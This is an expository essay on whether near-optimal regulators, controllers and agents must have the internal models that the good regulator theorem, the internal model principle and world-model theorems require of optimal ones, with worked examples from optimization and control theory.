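# Do near-optimal systems need the internal structure that optimal systems need?

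## What do the necessity theorems say, and what would an approximate version have to say?

A structural necessity theorem is a result of the form "any system that performs this well must have this internal structure". The best known is the good regulator theorem of 1970, from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The internal model principle is a related result from the mid-1970s in control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. In the 2020s AI researchers added world-model theorems, which concern agents (systems that choose actions) that can reach many different goals.

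These results are attractive because they let us infer a system's internal structure from its performance alone. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded from their theorem that a brain that regulates well enough for survival must form models of its surroundings. But the two older theorems assume optimal or perfect performance, and real brains and autopilots fall short of that. A proof about optimal systems applies to a system that falls a thousandth short of the best achievable score only if somebody also proves that the conclusion weakens by only a small, known amount. A theorem with that addition is an approximation-tolerant version of the original.

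### Regulators that keep outcomes predictable

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the system under regulation is in some random state S, say a cold night or a mild one. The regulator responds with an action R, such as running a heater, and a table giving the probability of each action in each state describes it completely. State and action together fix an outcome Z, here the temperature of the room. The regulator's score is the entropy of Z,

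H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which measures how spread out the outcomes are: 0 when one outcome is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin toss. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. Entropy rewards predictability and nothing else, so a heater that holds the room at 60 °C every night scores as well as one that holds it at 20 °C.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so its action is a function of the state, R = h(S).

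Most of the proof is a lemma that an optimal regulator produces a single outcome in each state. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes an action leading to outcome z₁ and sometimes one leading to z₂. Shifting probability from one action to the other can make p(z₁) and p(z₂) more unequal, which always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. For example, suppose half of all nights are cold, and the room ends up chilly only if the heater stays off on a cold night. A regulator that heats on three cold nights out of four leaves the room chilly one night in eight, for an entropy of about 0.54 bits. Heating on every cold night lowers the entropy to 0. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome, since this doesn't change the entropy, but Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as "unnecessarily complex". Each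 remaining optimal regulator is a function from states to actions.

Their title claims more than this. They themselves say that optimal regulators with needless randomness are not models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that h may be a constant, which seems more damaging. If the outcome depends only on the action, then doing the same thing every night is optimal, and the "model" carries no information about the weather. John Wentworth's repaired theorem of 2021 adds conditions meant to force a richer model.

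### Controllers that remove an error completely

The internal model principle has more content, because it concerns how things change over time. A controller drives a system, called the plant, so that some output follows a reference signal despite disturbances. The exosystem generates the reference signal and the disturbances. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, treated linear systems, in which the response to a sum of inputs is the sum of the separate responses. They proved that if a controller keeps the loop stable and removes the error between the output and the reference, and still does both after small changes in the system's parameters, then it must use feedback of the regulated output, and the feedback loop must contain a copy of the exosystem's dynamics.

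When a car on a long, even slope is back at exactly the set speed, the cruise controller's input, the error, is zero. Yet the controller must keep supplying the extra throttle that cancels the slope, so something inside it has to produce a constant signal from zero input. An integrator does this because its output u changes at a rate proportional to the error e, du/dt = k·e, and so holds its last value when e is zero. An integrator is an internal model of constant disturbances. For a sinusoidal disturbance, the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

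If regulation did not have to survive changes in the parameters, a controller could do without an integrator. It could measure the slope and calculate the right throttle from the car's exact weight. It would have no error until that weight changed, for example when a passenger got in. *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods* (Isidori and Marconi, 2008) describes methods of this kind, which compute the control signal in advance and require "perfect knowledge" of both the plant and the trajectory.

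Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restates the principle for plain finite sets, without assuming linearity. He assumes that the whole system settles down, that the error is then exactly zero, that outside signals reach the controller only through the error, and that the exosystem's state is detectable from the controller's. It follows that each settled state of the exosystem corresponds to a different state of the controller, and that the two move in step. Advancing the exosystem and then finding the corresponding controller state gives the same result as finding the corresponding controller state first and then advancing the controller. This is a copy in a much fuller sense than h(S). However, the result depends heavily on the assumptions. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examined the assumptions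 of an earlier version by Hepburn and Wonham and found one of them hard to motivate.

The linear version is also all-or-nothing. In *Robust Regulation of MIMO Systems* (Laakkonen, 2017), the condition is that the unstable part of the signal generator must exactly divide the controller's denominator. For a constant signal, the controller needs a factor 1/s in the usual notation. A leaky integrator, whose stored value slowly drains away, has a factor such as 1/(s + 0.001) instead, so it fails the condition. It would still fail if the leak were a million times slower.

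### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from an environment with finitely many states and actions. Its transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state after taking a given action in a given state. A policy maps the history so far and a goal to an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals ("reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher") or a choice between several such sequences. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

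The theorems' premise is already approximate because it allows some regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible performance. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) normalizes regret as δ = 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's probability of success and V* is the highest that any policy could reach. If the best policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the agent 72 per cent, the gap is 8 percentage points and δ is 0.1. Richens and colleagues call the same quantity a failure rate, and require a single δ below 1 to hold for every goal up to depth n.

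Richens and colleagues prove that one can compute a world model, meaning an estimate of every transition probability, from the policy of any such agent. The guaranteed error shrinks as goals get deeper or δ gets smaller. The proof assumes that the agent fully observes its environment, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities stay fixed. It also requires goals with more than one step. If an agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve with its next move, they prove that its policy places no limits on the transition probabilities, so optimality at such goals doesn't require a world model.

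### Required, sufficient, recoverable, represented

A necessity theorem is easy to confuse with its converse, a sufficiency theorem. Planning theory has long shown that an agent can behave optimally in a partly hidden world by using a belief state, a running estimate of how likely each hidden state is. Nayebi points out that these are sufficiency results, so they leave open whether an agent without a belief state could do equally well. The internal model principle holds in both directions. Isidori and Marconi give the sufficiency direction, in which a stable loop with error feedback and an internal model keeps its regulation when the plant's parameters vary, and Laakkonen proves necessity and sufficiency as separate lemmas. Engineers mostly use sufficiency, since they need to know what to build, but inferring a system's structure from its performance requires necessity.

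An observer may also be able to compute something from a system's behaviour that no part of the system represents. Suppose an agent consists of a table with one entry for each combination of history and goal. If the entries are good enough, the world-model theorem applies, and an observer could work out the transition probabilities by looking up the right entries. Yet no component of the table stores a probability or predicts anything. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a world model, but they don't claim that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

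Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, test for something stronger. They look for a pattern in the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) that tracks a feature of the world, then alter the pattern and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues note that a network's policy is a function of its activations, so any information in the policy must also be in the activations. But this holds for the network as a whole, across all the goals it might be given, and the information may still be spread across many activations or hard to read.

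In a partly hidden environment, different hidden dynamics can produce identical observations, and then nobody can recover the true dynamics from the agent's behaviour. Some internal structure can still be necessary. Nayebi shows that low regret can force the agent's memory to distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions.

The meaning of "model" is open to argument. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, and remarks that one can view even a bare policy as implicitly containing one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, distinguish "being a model", where the regulator behaves like a simplified copy of the system, from "having a model", where its states stand for beliefs about the system. They prove that an observer can consistently attribute beliefs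 to any successful regulator, under very few assumptions. However, those beliefs depend partly on how the observer interprets the regulator, and may be trivial. In general, it seems that the weaker the definition of "model", the more systems must have one. Conant and Ashby themselves remarked that one could make almost any claim of this kind true by adjusting the definitions.

### The template: a gap of ε, a distance of at most r(ε)

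An approximation-tolerant theorem needs a way to measure partial possession of a structure. Let V(x) be the score of a system x and V* the best achievable score, so that the performance gap is V* − V(x). Let D(x) be the distance between x and the nearest system with the required structure, with D(x) = 0 when x has it. An exact theorem then reads: if V(x) = V*, then D(x) = 0. The approximate version reads:

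if V(x) ≥ V* − ε, then D(x) ≤ r(ε).

The systems that satisfy the premise form the near-optimal set. We still have to find the function r. The world-model theorem already has this form, with δ in place of ε and the error in the transition probabilities as D.

In an approximate version of the good regulator theorem, D can measure the randomness left in the action once the state is known, but only if the theorem keeps a premise about simplicity. Without that premise, an optimal regulator may choose at random between equivalent actions, so D can be large even when the gap is exactly zero. The alternative is for D to measure the randomness left in the outcome, which the lemma rules out for every optimal regulator.

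Even with a sensible distance, r may not shrink to zero along with ε. It must do so if the possible systems form a closed and bounded set in finitely many dimensions and V and D vary continuously over it. If r did not shrink to zero, some sequence of systems approaching optimal performance would stay at least a fixed distance c from the structure. That sequence would have a limit point that was optimal but still at least c away, which contradicts the exact theorem. These conditions can fail in control theory because there may be no limit on loop gain, the factor by which a feedback loop amplifies an error before feeding it back as a correction. Wonham notes that feedback without an internal model can reduce the error, but only with high gain. In a plant that stays stable at any gain, the error can be made arbitrarily close to zero this way. If D is 0 when the internal model is present and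 1 when it is absent, then r(ε) = 1 for every ε above zero. The world-model theorem has a milder form of the problem. At a fixed goal depth, its error bound stays above zero even for an optimal agent, because the recovery relies on finitely many either-or choices, which cannot determine a probability exactly.

Or r may shrink as it should and still be too large to be useful. A constant guess of one half is never wrong about a probability by more than one half, so a theorem that guarantees no better than this establishes nothing about the agent. Rare events are harder, because an error of one percentage point is small for a transition that happens half the time but is ten times the probability itself for one that happens once in a thousand. Richens and colleagues accept that there can be unlikely transitions that an imperfect agent need not have learned.

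The structure may also stop being necessary once δ reaches a threshold. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the world-model theorem to agents that randomize, but its proof requires δ below one half, while the version for deterministic agents allows any δ below 1. Each goal in the proof offers two incompatible options, at least one of which has a success probability of one half or more. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, and then carries out its choice perfectly, never loses more than half of the best success probability, even though its tosses contain no information about the environment. Those goals therefore don't require the structure when δ is one half or more, though other goals might still force such an agent to encode something.

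A large r can therefore have two causes. The proof may be loose, in which case a better one would give a smaller r. Or the near-optimal set may contain systems far from the required structure, and then no proof can give a small r. The smallest correct r is the largest value of D in the near-optimal set, so finding one near-optimal system with a large D shows that every correct r must be at least that large.

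## How different can two nearly optimal solutions be?

Optimization theory studies near-optimal sets for any kind of problem. By convention it minimizes a loss f instead of maximizing a score, so the performance gap of a solution x is f(x) − min f. If an exact theorem shows that every optimal solution has some structure, then any solution within a distance d of an optimal one is within d of one with that structure. A bound on the distance to the nearest optimal solution can therefore serve as the function r(ε) in an approximation-tolerant version of the theorem.

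### Well-posed and ill-posed problems

In the early 1960s the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov identified a class of minimization problems in which any solution with loss close enough to the minimum must be close to the optimal solution. A problem is Tikhonov well-posed if it has exactly one optimal solution and every sequence of solutions whose loss tends to the minimum converges to that solution. *Well-Posed Optimization Problems* (Dontchev and Zolezzi, 1993) is a book-length treatment of the subject.

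The function

f(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴)

satisfies the first condition but not the second. Its only minimum is at x = 0, where the loss is 0. The loss climbs to one half at x = 1 and x = −1 and then sinks back towards zero, so that f(10) is about 0.01 and f(100) about 0.0001. For ε = 0.01 the near-optimal set consists of the numbers within about 0.1 of zero and all numbers beyond about 10 in either direction. Tightening ε to 0.0001 shrinks the middle piece to a radius of 0.01 and pushes the outer pieces out beyond 100, but they never disappear. The largest distance from the optimum is therefore infinite for every positive ε, and zero when ε is exactly zero.

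An optimization algorithm can end up in such a region, and someone watching only the loss would conclude that it had found the minimum. *A New Notion of Tykhonov Well-Posedness for Optimization Problems* (Chen, Hoang and Long, 2023) applies Newton's method to x²e^(−x), which also has its only minimum at 0. Newton's method uses the slope and curvature at the current point to choose the next one. Starting from 0.6, it moves first to 21.6, where the loss is about 0.0000002, and every later step takes it further from 0.

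Ioffe and Lucchetti (2005), in *Generic Well-Posedness in Minimization Problems*, give an equivalent test that Furi and Vignoli discovered. Under mild conditions, a problem is well-posed exactly when the diameter of the near-optimal set, meaning the largest distance between two of its members, shrinks to zero along with ε. It also matters when the loss itself is only approximately known. Beer and Lucchetti (1991), in *Convex optimization and the epi-distance topology*, showed that for convex losses well-posedness is the minimal condition under which near-minimizers of an approximate loss converge to the true optimum as the approximation improves. (A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points.)

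Limiting the search can rule out distant near-optimal solutions. If x has to lie between −5 and 5, then x²/(1 + x⁴) becomes well-posed, because the loss at the ends is about 0.04 and for any smaller ε the near-optimal solutions form a single interval around 0. Convexity also works in finitely many dimensions, where a convex function with a single minimizer is always well-posed. *Genericity of Well-Posed Vector Optimization Problems* (Rocca, 2021) gives a counterexample in infinitely many dimensions, where the loss is the sum of xₙ²/n² over all n. The only optimum has every xₙ equal to zero, yet changing the ten-thousandth variable to 100 adds just 0.0001 to the loss. The set of all possible controllers is also infinite-dimensional, because a controller can have any number of internal variables, so even a convex control problem may not be well-posed.

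### How fast the near-optimal set shrinks

Well-posedness guarantees that r(ε) tends to zero, but the rate could be uselessly slow. To get a rate, one needs to know how steeply the loss rises away from the optimum. Let c(t) be the smallest performance gap among all solutions at distance t from the optimum. Chen and colleagues prove that a problem is well-posed exactly when

f(x) ≥ min f + c(distance from x to the optimum)

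for some function c that is zero at t = 0 and can approach zero only if t does. A solution with a gap of at most ε then has c(distance) ≤ ε, and reading c backwards gives a bound on the distance. For x²/(1 + x⁴) the smallest gap at distance t is t²/(1 + t⁴), which returns to zero as t grows, so no suitable c exists.

The commonest choice is c(t) = (μ/2)t², where μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. If the gap is at most ε, then (μ/2)d² ≤ ε, and so

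d ≤ √(2ε/μ).

With ε = 0.01, the near-optimal set lies within a radius of 0.1 if μ = 2 and a radius of 1 if μ = 0.02. Halving the radius requires dividing ε by four.

No better rate is possible for smooth losses. The slope is zero at a smooth minimum, so at a small distance d from it the loss rises by at most (L/2)d² for some constant L, and every solution within √(2ε/L) of the minimum belongs to the near-optimal set. If L = 2, for instance, a performance gap of one millionth allows a distance of one thousandth. Some losses are flatter, such as f(x) = x⁴, where the radius is the fourth root of ε and a gap of one ten-thousandth allows a distance of 0.1.

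When there are several parameters, the shallowest direction determines μ. For example, f(x, y) = x² + 0.01y² has μ = 0.02. With a gap of 0.01, y can be off by as much as 1, but x by at most 0.1. If the structure of interest depends on x alone, the general bound is ten times too large, and if it depends on y, the bound is exact. A different loss function would give a different μ for the same solutions.

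Some minima are V-shaped rather than rounded. Burke and Deng (2002), in *Weak Sharp Minima Revisited*, study losses that satisfy

f(x) ≥ min f + α·(distance from x to the nearest optimum),

which gives d ≤ ε/α, a linear rate. They trace the idea to work by Polyak and Cromme in the late 1970s. With α = 1, a gap of 0.01 allows an error of only 0.01. Sharp minima often arise where a constraint cuts off further improvement. A driver who wants to cover 100 kilometres as fast as a limit of 100 km/h allows should drive at exactly the limit, and each km/h below it costs at least 0.6 minutes. If the driver arrives within 0.06 minutes of the best legal time, then a constant speed must have been within 0.1 km/h of the limit.

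### Many optima, and finitely many options

The loss f(x, y) = (x + y − 1)² is zero along a whole line, which includes both (0, 1) and (1000, −999). Because the loss is flat in this direction, two optimal solutions can be arbitrarily far apart. A growth condition can still hold if we measure distance to the set of optima instead of to a single one. Penot (1998), in *Well-Behavior, Well-Posedness and Nonsmooth Analysis*, shows that for a broad class of quadratic losses with flat directions, the gap is at least a constant times the squared distance to that set. Here the constant is 2, so a solution with a gap of 0.01 lies within about 0.07 of the line.

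For a necessity theorem, closeness to the set of optima is enough if every optimum has the required structure. Conant and Ashby's theorem meets this condition only with its premise about simplicity.

Separate optima cause more trouble when they are almost, but not exactly, equally good. Suppose a loss has two valleys, one with its minimum at x = 1, where the loss is 0, and the other with its minimum at x = −1, where the loss is 0.005. In both valleys, the loss rises from the minimum by four times the squared distance. As long as ε is below 0.005, every near-optimal solution lies within about 0.035 of the optimum. When ε reaches 0.005, x = −1 also becomes near-optimal, and the largest distance jumps to 2. The problem is well-posed and may satisfy a quadratic growth condition, but μ can be at most 0.0025, because the loss has risen by only 0.005 at a distance of 2. The curvature at the optimum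 is 8, which is 3,200 times larger. Measuring how the loss responds to small changes around the optimum therefore gives a valid bound for nearby solutions but no information about the other valley.

A small change in a problem can move the exact optimum much further than it moves the near-optimal set. If the second floor in this example dropped by 0.01, the exact optimum would jump from 1 to −1, but the near-optimal set for ε = 0.01 would contain both floors before and after the drop. *Approximations and solution estimates in optimization* shows more generally that, under a suitable measure of distance between problems, near-optimal solutions shift at most in proportion to the change in the problem.

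With finitely many options, r(ε) is zero when ε is small enough. A solution with a smaller gap than the second-best option must be optimal, so it has the structure exactly. The guarantee may also hold for larger gaps, since the second-best option may have the structure too. Suppose three controllers cost 100, 101 and 104 euros a month to run, and only the third lacks the structure. Then every controller with a gap below 4 euros has the structure, and the guarantee fails at 4 euros.

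If the system may choose at random among the options and only its average cost counts, the guarantee weakens gradually as the allowed gap ε grows. A system that uses the third controller with probability p has an average gap of at least 4p euros, so p ≤ ε/4. With a gap of 1 euro, for example, p is at most 1/4. This is a sharp minimum with α equal to the 4-euro gap, and the bound on p is linear in ε.

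A finite set of options can be so large that the threshold hardly matters in practice. Twenty yes-or-no settings give more than a million options, and two options that differ only in a rare situation may perform almost equally well on average.

### What Ekeland's principle gives

It is often hard to prove a growth condition for a complicated loss. Ekeland's variational principle, from 1974, needs much less. The loss must be bounded below and lower semicontinuous (its value at a limit point can't exceed the values that lead up to it), and the space must be complete, meaning that it contains the limits of its convergent sequences. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, the principle starts from any solution x with a gap of at most ε. There is then a solution x̂ within √ε of x whose loss is no higher, and x̂ exactly minimizes the changed loss

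f(y) + √ε·|y − x̂|.

Every near-optimal solution is therefore close to an exact optimum of a slightly different problem. The principle doesn't guarantee that the solution is near an optimum of the original problem. In the first example, f(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴), the loss at x = 100 is just under 0.0001, and √ε is 0.01. This point exactly minimizes f(y) + 0.01·|y − 100|, because moving to the true optimum at 0 would reduce the original loss by less than 0.0001 but add a penalty of 1.

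This limits its use for necessity theorems. If the exact theorem also applied to the changed loss, x̂ would have the structure, and x would be within √ε of x̂. But the added penalty measures distance from one particular solution, and the theorems don't usually allow for such a term. For instance, Conant and Ashby's proof is about entropy, and the sum of an entropy and a distance is not generally an entropy.

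If f is differentiable, its slope at x̂ is at most √ε, so near every near-optimal solution there is one where the loss is almost level. The loss can also be almost level at solutions that are far from optimal. In Penot's example, 1 − exp(−x²), the slope at x = 4 is less than one millionth, although the loss is almost 1, its upper bound. A search that has stopped improving may therefore be far from optimal, so showing that a system meets the near-optimality premise of a necessity theorem requires comparing its score with the best achievable score.

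Mathematicians have also used Ekeland's principle to show that well-posed problems are common. Rocca notes that if a loss has a minimum at x̄, adding a·|x − x̄| makes the problem well-posed for any positive a, however small. Ioffe and Lucchetti survey stronger results showing that most problems in many classes are well-posed, where "most" has a precise topological meaning. These results depend on how one defines closeness between losses. Under one standard definition, Mosco convergence, most convex losses in infinitely many dimensions instead have no lower bound, and so no minimum.

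Even where most problems are well-posed, near-optimal solutions may approach the optimum slowly as ε shrinks. Adding 0.0001·|x| to x²/(1 + x⁴) makes it well-posed, with its minimum at 0, but for ε = 0.01 the near-optimal set still includes points almost as far out as 99.

### Controlling a system with a wrong model

Linear-quadratic control shows the square-root law at work on models. The state xₜ of the plant is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, which changes according to

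xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + wₜ,

where uₜ is the control input and wₜ is random noise. The cost is the long-run average of a quadratic penalty on the state and the input. An engineer who knows the matrices A and B can solve what is called a Riccati equation to find the optimal controller, which has the form uₜ = K·xₜ. An engineer who doesn't know them can estimate them from data and compute K as if the estimates were exact. This practice is called certainty equivalence.

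Mania, Tu and Recht proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) that if the estimates of A and B are both within η of the truth, and η is small enough, the performance gap is at most C·η², where C depends on the plant and the penalties. Their proof first shows that an error of η changes the solution of the Riccati equation, and with it K, by an amount of order η. The cost depends smoothly on K and is lowest at the optimal K, so a change of order η in K raises the cost only by an amount of order η². So the gap stays within ε for any model error up to √(ε/C), as long as the error is small enough for the theorem to apply.

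Suppose a plant with a single state variable follows xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, with equal penalties on x² and u². The optimal controller is u = −0.618x. An engineer who thinks the coefficient of xₜ is 1.1 instead of 1 will compute u = −0.703x, which gives a penalty 1.3 per cent above the minimum. If the engineer thinks the coefficient is 1.2, the excess is 5.2 per cent, so doubling the error quadruples the excess.

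The result requires η to be small because a controller based on a bad enough model fails to stabilize the plant. Mania and colleagues compare their result with an earlier method by Dean and colleagues that explicitly allows for model error. That method's guaranteed gap shrinks only in proportion to η, but the guarantee covers larger errors. The constant C is larger when the optimally controlled plant is slow to settle.

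The theorem gives an upper bound on cost, so it shows that model errors of order √ε are possible but doesn't rule out much larger ones. The one-variable plant allows much larger errors. Suppose the engineer believes that the coefficients of xₜ and uₜ are about 1.45 and 2, when both are really 1. The Riccati equation still gives u = −0.618x, so the controller is still optimal. The task requires only the correct gain, and many wrong pairs of coefficients produce it. With different penalties, the same wrong model would generally give a wrong gain, so good performance on several tasks would restrict the model more. The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues likewise relies on an agent that performs well at many goals.

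When the controller sees only noisy measurements of the state, different models can perform equally well. Applying any invertible linear transformation to the state variables, and adjusting the matrices to match, gives a model that predicts the same measurements and leads to the same control. Even optimal performance therefore doesn't determine which variables the controller uses internally. For this reason, Mania and colleagues assume only that the estimates are close to the true matrices after a suitable change of coordinates. A necessity theorem about such controllers must also allow for a change of coordinates in its distance D.

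### Near-rational firms

Economists have described the same effect in markets. *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia* (Akerlof and Yellen, 1985) presents a model in which some firms leave their prices and wages unchanged when demand shifts. A firm's profit is nearly level around the best price, so a firm whose price is off by a small fraction s loses a share of its profit of order s². If that share were exactly s², a price 5 per cent away from the best one would cost the firm 0.25 per cent of its profit. The firm therefore has little reason to correct the error, even though the effect on output and employment is of order s.

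When everyone in a fully classical economy optimizes, a change in the level of demand changes prices but not output. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* shows that this can fail in a competitive market if some firms follow the near-rational policy of hiring and producing more whenever demand rises. In Akerlof and Yellen's model, if each inertial firm is within ε of its maximum profit, total output can differ from the classical prediction by an amount of order √ε.

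## Does the good regulator theorem survive small errors?

If the entropy of the outcome is only close to its minimum, Conant and Ashby's lemma that each system state has a single outcome still holds approximately. But their theorem's conclusion, that the regulator is a model of the system, can fail.

### What is left of the entropy argument

Take a greenhouse with a vent that should be open on sunny days and shut on dull ones. If the vent is in the right position, the temperature stays inside a safe range, and otherwise it leaves the range. A controller that is always right has an outcome entropy of 0. If it errs on one day in a hundred, the entropy is

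−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Conversely, one of the two outcomes must occur on at least about 99 per cent of days if the entropy is at most 0.08 bits, and on more than 99.9 per cent if it is at most 0.01 bits.

The same reasoning applies whenever some regulator could hold the outcome fixed, so that the minimum entropy is 0. The randomness left in the outcome once we know the state, H(Z|S), can't exceed the total entropy H(Z). With a performance gap of ε bits, H(Z|S) is therefore at most ε bits, so r(ε) = ε. If different actions in the same state always lead to different outcomes, as with the vent, the same bound applies to the randomness in the action.

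The guarantee is looser when the regulator can't hold the outcome fixed. Suppose that, whatever the vent does, the greenhouse stays in its temperature range on 50 per cent of days and goes out of range on 49 per cent. The vent matters only on the remaining 1 per cent. Entropy is lowest if the controller keeps the temperature in range on those days, which gives a 51 to 49 split. A controller that tosses a coin on those days raises the entropy by only 0.0002 bits, but it leaves 0.01 bits of randomness in the outcome given the state, almost fifty times the increase in entropy.

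The proof explains why. Suppose that in some state a regulator takes one action with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took the first action in that state, and B the distribution if it always took the second. Its actual distribution is a mixture of the two, with entropy

H(qA + (1 − q)B) = q·H(A) + (1 − q)·H(B) + J.

J is never negative, and for q strictly between 0 and 1 it is zero only if A and B are identical. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2025) uses this property of entropy, called concavity, to prove an exact result. The same property also gives an approximate result, because neither H(A) nor H(B) can be below the minimum, so a regulator with a gap of at most ε must have J ≤ ε. But if the state is rare, A and B are nearly the same whatever happens in it, so J is tiny and the bound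 barely restricts what the regulator does there. The regulator's behaviour is therefore nearly deterministic on average, but it may be completely random in a rare state.

To keep their proof short, Conant and Ashby also assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. Harwood shows that the proof doesn't need this assumption, which would be a poor one for near-optimal regulators. A regulator that holds a room at 20 °C every night and one that holds it at 60 °C on 999 nights out of 1,000 produce very different outcomes, but the entropies of those outcomes differ by only about 0.01 bits.

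### How a small tolerance removes the model

Now suppose that 99 per cent of days are sunny and 1 per cent are dull. To reach zero outcome entropy, a controller has to treat the two kinds of day differently. But a vent left permanently open fails only on dull days, so its outcome entropy is just 0.08 bits. If we accept any regulator within 0.1 bits of the optimum, the open vent qualifies, although its position carries no information about the weather.

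Conant and Ashby's premise about simplicity excludes only needless randomness, so it doesn't rule out the open vent, which is as simple as the optimal controller by that standard. If simplicity also means making fewer distinctions, the open vent is simpler, and choosing the simpler regulator means choosing the one without a model.

The model that a near-optimal controller lacks can be arbitrarily detailed. If the 1 per cent of dull days is divided among a thousand kinds of storm, each needing its own vent setting, the optimal controller needs a table with 1,001 entries. A vent fixed at the sunny-day setting still fails on only 1 per cent of days, and the entropy of the outcome is still 0.08 bits.

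Whether this is a large departure from the theorem depends on how we define the distance D. The fixed vent and the optimal controller take the same action on 99 per cent of days, so they are close if D measures how often they disagree. But they are far apart if D compares how many states each one distinguishes.

A third option is to measure how much a regulator's action reveals about the state. The mutual information I(S;R) is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. In the original greenhouse, where the vent has two positions and always matters, the vent's position and the resulting temperature together reveal the weather. If we know the position, our remaining uncertainty about the weather is therefore the same as our uncertainty about the outcome, which is at most H(Z). It follows that

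I(S;R) ≥ H(S) − H(Z).

If sunny and dull days are equally common, H(S) is 1 bit, so a controller that keeps the entropy of the outcome to 0.08 bits must have at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather. If only one day in a hundred is dull, H(S) is 0.08 bits, and the controller needs no information. In both cases, a gap of ε lowers the required information by exactly ε bits. The open vent can do without a model in the second case because even a perfect controller needs only 0.08 bits.

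Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a more general inequality in 2004 that holds for every regulator, optimal or not. The reduction in entropy, H(S) − H(Z), is at most the mutual information I(S;R) plus the largest reduction that any regulator could achieve without information about the state. However, this second term is a maximum over all possible distributions of the state, including ones that never occur. It can be so large that the inequality can hold even when I(S;R) is zero, in cases where good regulation clearly needs some information.

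### Thermostats and partial information

A long argument about thermostats followed Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024). Richard Kennaway objected that the theorem doesn't apply to thermostats, because they measure the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and never the weather. Harwood replied that one can divide time into steps and let the temperature at one step influence the action at the next. Kennaway answered that the thermostat still wouldn't sense the weather, and that even precise temperature control needs only a PID controller, which computes its response from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

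Another participant pointed out that the theorem is about optimal regulators, and PID controllers are not optimal in general. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means the theorem has no consequences for the controllers people actually use unless somebody proves an approximate version.

Conant and Ashby thought that regulation by feedback could only partly succeed. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain raises heat production when the cow's blood cools. The correction can't start until the blood has cooled, so some variation always remains. A cow that senses cold air at the skin can respond before its blood cools. They nevertheless state that their theorem covers both regulation by feedback and regulation that acts in advance.

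Harwood's later post addresses part of the difficulty. It considers a regulator that sees an observation X that is only statistically related to the state. Any such regulator that minimizes entropy without needless randomness behaves as if it computed the posterior distribution P(S|X), the probability of each state given X, and acted on that alone. John Wentworth had already proved this for regulators that maximize expected utility, but was unsure whether it held for entropy, because the best action for one observation can depend on the regulator's actions for others. Harwood stresses that the result concerns behaviour, not internal structure. It also covers only a single decision, so it doesn't settle the dispute about thermostats, whose actions affect their later measurements.

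### Why later tasks can force a real model

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) goes further and derives what a regulator must store. The regulator makes an observation X and keeps a summary M of it. Later it receives a second piece of information, Y, which determines its task, and it chooses an action using only M and Y. If the regulator knew the task in advance, it could work out the action immediately and store only that action.

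The theorem's main premises are that the regulator maximizes expected utility, that it stores as little information as it can while doing so, and that the set of possible tasks is rich. A set of tasks is rich if, whenever two observations lead to different posteriors, their best actions differ in at least one task. The conclusion is that M takes the same value for two observations exactly when they lead to the same posterior.

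In the proof, if two observations lead to the same posterior, every later task has the same best action after either of them, so storing the difference would waste memory. But if they lead to different posteriors, some task requires different actions, so the regulator has to store the difference. This makes M a model in a much more substantial sense than a table from states to actions, although M need not list the probabilities themselves and only needs a different label for each posterior.

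Suppose a regulator reads a barometer in the morning, and in the afternoon can buy a ticket that pays 1 euro if it rains. The price may be anything from 0 to 1 euro. The regulator should buy whenever the price is below p, the probability of rain given the morning's reading. Two readings with p = 0.60 and p = 0.62 require different decisions at a price of 0.61 euros, so an optimal regulator must remember which one it saw.

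A regulator that remembers 0.61 in both cases makes a mistake only when the price falls between the remembered number and the true one, and then it loses at most one cent. If all prices are equally likely, remembering q instead of p costs on average

(p − q)²/2,

which is 0.00005 euros here. If a regulator's memory doesn't distinguish certain readings, the best it can do is act on their average p. A regulator whose average loss is at most ε must therefore have a memory that determines p with a root-mean-square error of at most √(2ε). For this set of tasks, Wentworth's theorem does have an approximation-tolerant version, with the same square-root rate as a smooth minimum.

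The premise about minimal storage also holds up better here than simplicity did in the greenhouse, because the model becomes coarser but doesn't disappear. An exact regulator needs a separate memory value for every possible p. If all values of p are equally common, a regulator that distinguishes only ten evenly spaced values loses about 0.0004 euros per ticket, or 0.25% of what the optimal regulator earns.

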